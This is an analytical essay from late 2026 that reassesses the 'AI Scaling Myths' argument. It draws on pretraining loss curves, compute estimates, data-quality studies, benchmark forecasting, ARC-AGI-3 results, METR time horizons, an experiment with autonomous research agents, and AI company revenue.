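
Whether reasoning models count as progress from "scaling alone" depends on what scaling means. If it means using more compute on whatever works, they do, but so would almost any progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing more specifically about extrapolating the laws that link loss to parameters, data and compute. Those laws don't cover the new training signal that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks adds. On that reading, reasoning models support the claim that scaling alone isn't enough, but they also undercut any suggestion that abilities would stall when pretraining did.

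### How large are the 2026 models?

OpenAI has not confirmed Epoch AI's forecast. Its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no figure for computing power.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, and often much less. That is under five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. If training compute had kept growing fourfold a year, the trend Epoch AI examined in its study of scaling through 2030, a leading model in 2026 would have used roughly a hundred times as much as GPT-4.

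According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. Epoch AI had pointed out that if a large model writes training data for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the larger model's compute should count toward the smaller one's total.

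So most of these models used little of the additional computing power that Epoch AI described in 2024 as physically possible. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected training compute to grow as developers made smaller models more capable. They did not predict in the essay that efficiency would improve so fast that a company could lead the field with training runs of this size.

### OpenAI's perplexity measurements

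Outsiders mostly had to guess whether pretraining itself was still improving at the leading companies until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He wants developers to compare perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. This is almost the opposite of "AI Scaling Myths", which describes perplexity as "more or less irrelevant to end users".

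OpenAI measured how well 13 of its base models (the models as they stood after pretraining), from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's curve and compared losses with a measure of ability. The scores below come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The perplexities assume natural logarithms, the convention Raschka (2026) describes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

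| Model | Loss on held-out code | Perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | – |

GPT-4.5 does better here than its reputation suggests. It predicted code better than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, so the extra pretraining probably did improve its abilities somewhat. But o1 gained more than 15 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in the loss. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually sets a minimum for its abilities but not a maximum.

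Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If that's right, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 the main exception. This would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that scaling alone is very unlikely to lead to AGI.

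Perplexity still matters. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The base model's perplexity and the release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in capability scores. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point annual gain of the best open models, so roughly half of the progress was associated with better prediction. The essay's claim about particular abilities has held up better. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

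### The sudden drop in 2026

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR also found that the rise in capability scores hadn't sped up nearly as much.

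LessWrong user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) thinks a backlog explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply all of that research together, on computing power it had not yet used. gw offers this as the ordinary explanation, which any alternative would have to improve on, and doesn't claim to know that it happened.

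The backlog explanation seems plausible. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year, about a third of the rate since February. If gw is right, the slower rate is a better guide to future progress. Anthropic's record gives gw some support. Its loss fell by 0.034 in the fifteen months to June 2024, didn't change until February 2025, and then fell by 0.042 by the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, its best public model. After the stall, the loss fell at about its old pace, although Anthropic's unreleased models have reached lower losses and 机器之心 describes the 2026 decline as much steeper.

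The measurement may also be inaccurate. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, and points out that newer models train on more code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov got much the same result with web text as with code, which is reassuring, but only for open models. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this.

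The chart plots loss against dates, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from scale. Raschka takes it as proof that pretraining isn't plateauing, but would still like to see the same plot against training FLOP. Even that plot might not cleanly separate the effects of scale and better algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements do little or nothing in small training runs and become valuable in large ones, so the gain depends on both the algorithm and the compute.

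### Data after the easy text ran out

The essay's YouTube estimate depends almost entirely on how much of the site is usable speech. If every minute were speech, the site would yield roughly 30 trillion tokens, which is the upper limit. If one minute in ten were, it would yield 3 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor's guess of well below 15 trillion only requires that less than half be usable, which seems a safe assumption.

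Leading developers now probably need far more than that. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that these developers train models on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla results recommend, to keep the models cheap to run. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens, more than six times what Aschenbrenner thought Common Crawl held after deduplication.

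Patel and Han also measured how much improvements in training data have helped. They took a published model design and a public text dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Aschenbrenner had assumed about threefold a year.

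Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about two million times less than GPT-4, and they warn against reading too much into the comparison. Small models benefit more from carefully chosen text, whereas large ones can absorb a lot of poor text. Much of the work on model design was meant to make very large runs possible, and small experiments can't measure that benefit. Still, the result weakens the essay's focus on the volume of text, since developers gained a great deal by choosing text better.

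Developers can gain only so much by choosing better text from a fixed supply, so the essay's doubt that synthetic data could add to the volume of training text matters more than it did in 2024. Patel and Han say the leading companies obviously use synthetic data widely, but they didn't test whether it can enlarge a body of text without making models worse. If it can't, they think the main source of progress in pretraining will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this. Pretraining has continued to improve, but the question about synthetic data is still open.

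### Are the biggest models the best again?

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor used price as a proxy for model size and found that each leading company's best model was apparently not its biggest. Price has since become a worse proxy because the cost of a task now depends on how much a model writes while reasoning as well as on the price per token. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results from fewer tokens, with Astra offered for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient model for everyday work.

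Anthropic put four models through post-training together, which were, from smallest to largest, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. By Anthropic's figures, Fable 5.2 is also the most capable model it has released, with a score of 179.4 against 177.4 for Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 overtook Fable 5.1, which came out a month earlier and scored 174.6. A newer model from a smaller class can still beat an older one from a larger class, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2024. Within a single generation, though, larger models still have an advantage, and Anthropic evidently thinks it is worth selling.

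## Do the gains reach unfamiliar tasks and real work?

Narayanan and Kapoor also questioned how much a falling loss matters. They doubted whether anyone could predict new abilities from it, whether models could do tasks unlike those in their training data, and whether models with high benchmark scores would be useful in real work.

### Predicting scores and predicting abilities

Researchers who want to forecast a model's score on a task often fit a curve such as this one:

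score = a × exp(c × x) + b

Here x is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts held-out text, and a, b and c are constants chosen to fit that task. If the curve worked for most tasks, the essay's objection about emergent abilities would be much weaker, because developers could predict future scores from the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved in this smooth way. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

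The choice of held-out text mattered too. On one question-answering task, which of two training datasets came out better depended on whether the researchers measured the loss on web pages or on computer code. That is a reason for caution about OpenAI's perplexity record, which comes from code alone.

Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments. A reading test called BoolQ showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too close together, but it showed a clearer trend in a set with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues say better techniques may overcome the problem, so 39% probably understates how much is predictable in principle.

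Later work has done better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports useful forecasts of a model's pass rate from models trained with less compute, as long as some of them used at least about a hundredth of its compute. Forecasts based only on models below that level were unreliable.

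*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that loss also tracks ability closely when models share the same training data, even if they differ in size and design. But developers change their data all the time, and they now do much more to a model after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute can differ widely on the same task.

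All these forecasts start from a test that somebody has already written and that other models have already taken. The same is true of the indexes that combine many benchmarks. For its index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this formula:

probability of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. Epoch AI can estimate b only after several models have tried the question, so the formula can't say how hard an untested task will be.

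An average score can therefore be predictable even when the individual abilities it measures are not. Suppose a benchmark covers 50 abilities, and models acquire each one suddenly, at a different scale. The average climbs steadily, two points at a time, but we can't tell from the curve which ability comes next. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about predicting particular abilities, but they were too dismissive of average scores, which researchers can forecast fairly well over a hundredfold increase in compute.

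### Puzzles without instructions

The researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests, the best-known tests of the kind behind the essay's sceptical guess about unfamiliar tasks. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so recalling text doesn't help much. In 2024, models that did well in professional exams failed many puzzles that ordinary people could solve, which made the sceptical guess look reasonable. As late as May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version.

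The third version, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player must explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the leading models scored under 1% at launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes very different results half a year later. The November scores for GPT-6.2 Astra are ARC Prize's, as reported in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

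| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Leading models | – | under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapted one preserves its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the higher score to the adapted setup, which contains no information about the games, so the model still has to work them out. Still, memory seems to have been the main obstacle. GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard setup rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, but with the adapted setup it was above 98% at both.

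GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which matters because the test measures learning efficiency. The AI critic Gary Marcus found the result impressive, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he denied that it proved AGI and expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

A result in mathematics is new in a different sense, because the answer was in no training set and differed from what many researchers expected. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2, so a model that repeated expert opinion would have given that answer. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication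 Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For tables with 10,000 rows, that means about one billion steps instead of three billion, ignoring constant factors. Outside researchers have independently proved the faster method.

Proving theorems is still a familiar kind of task, with many examples in the training data. Someone could defend the essay's sceptical guess by counting all of mathematical proof as one task, but the guess would then imply very little about a plateau, since a model could keep producing new theorems without any new kind of data. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain away because it gives neither the rules nor the goals. A developer could still train a model on its own games of the same type, so a perfect score wouldn't show that the model can handle unfamiliar situations in general. But the guess has failed as a description of what language models can't do.

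These results are much weaker evidence about scale, because outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-6 Astra's improvement came from pretraining and how much from later training. Results from the ARC Prize contest, where programs must run offline, suggest that size isn't essential. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%. Faisal attributes the gains to symbolic reasoning and to methods that adapt a system during the test. Entrants build these programs for one test, so their scores are better evidence about techniques than about general ability.

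### Where progress sped up

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether AI progress had accelerated. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the later data. Progress had clearly sped up on three measures: Epoch AI's general index, its mathematics index and METR's time horizons. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

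The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, with no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change. Still, the three measures that did show acceleration rely mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

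METR's time horizon is the most quoted of these measures. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of its tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled around every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had by then reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

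The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), added the uncertainty about human working times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the set it introduced in January 2026, and had estimated the rest.

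A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do every 27-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and are mostly about software. The human times are for someone new to the project, who would be slower than an experienced employee. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

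Internal company records show how large the difference can be. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. In METR's tests, the best models have about the same success rate on tasks roughly ten times as long. Results at OpenAI also varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

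Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much bigger gap at 80% reliability. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own work. This is a harsh test, because some of the tasks people give an agent may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them are, no agent could reach 80% reliability at any task length. The tenfold gap at 50% reliability is probably a better guide, but even that gap makes a benchmark horizon a poor estimate of the work a company can hand over.

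### Six days to answer a research question

Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run a direct test of open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers by AI researchers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

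They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They had reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and run hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents failed at deciding what was worth doing. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of rethinking the project.

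This matters for the essay's argument about self-play. If an AI reviewer could reliably recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts as a reward to train models on open-ended work, much as they train models on mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether their reviewers could recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

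Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and had their own answers to the same questions. The team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have come out since. METR's November tests had similar results, however. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that judgment lags well behind coding, but not that the lag will last.

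### Faster developers and growing revenue

An agent that can't finish a project alone can still save people time. METR tried to measure how much in randomised trials where developers did some tasks with AI and some without. In early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which newer models made developers materially faster.

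By then the method no longer worked properly. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it. The trial therefore missed tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, and METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than it measured. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time one task took no longer showed how much they got done.

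Asking people how much faster they work isn't a good substitute. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that METR found engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic's researchers estimated that an early version of its Mythos model sped up their work about fourfold. Todd prefers an outside estimate of 1.6 times, which would speed up overall AI progress by only about 1.2 times, because research also needs computing power.

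METR's later study of Anthropic gave a higher figure. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The result doesn't contradict the rejected papers, since people can supply the judgment while agents do the engineering. OpenAI describes this division of labour in *Research acceleration* (2026), where people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth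 in code and experiments.

The clearest sign of usefulness outside the AI companies is that customers pay. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Revenue on this scale is hard to reconcile with the idea that benchmark gains have no practical value.

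But revenue measures what customers spend, not what they gain. If a company spends a million dollars on Anthropic's AI and still produces the same goods with the same staff, Anthropic's revenue rises by a million dollars while the company's productivity, or output per hour of work, stays the same. Total output is also an imperfect measure of productivity gains, because it includes the construction of data centres whether or not anyone uses them well. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that this construction has so far raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom. He calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

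Anthropic's sales are also still only about 0.2% of US output, at an annual rate based on $17 billion a quarter, and some of its customers are abroad. Even if every dollar spent on its models produced two dollars of value, the effect would be hard to see in national statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor's later argument about slow adoption predicts weak productivity figures, but at this level of spending the figures would look much the same if businesses were adopting AI quickly and profitably.
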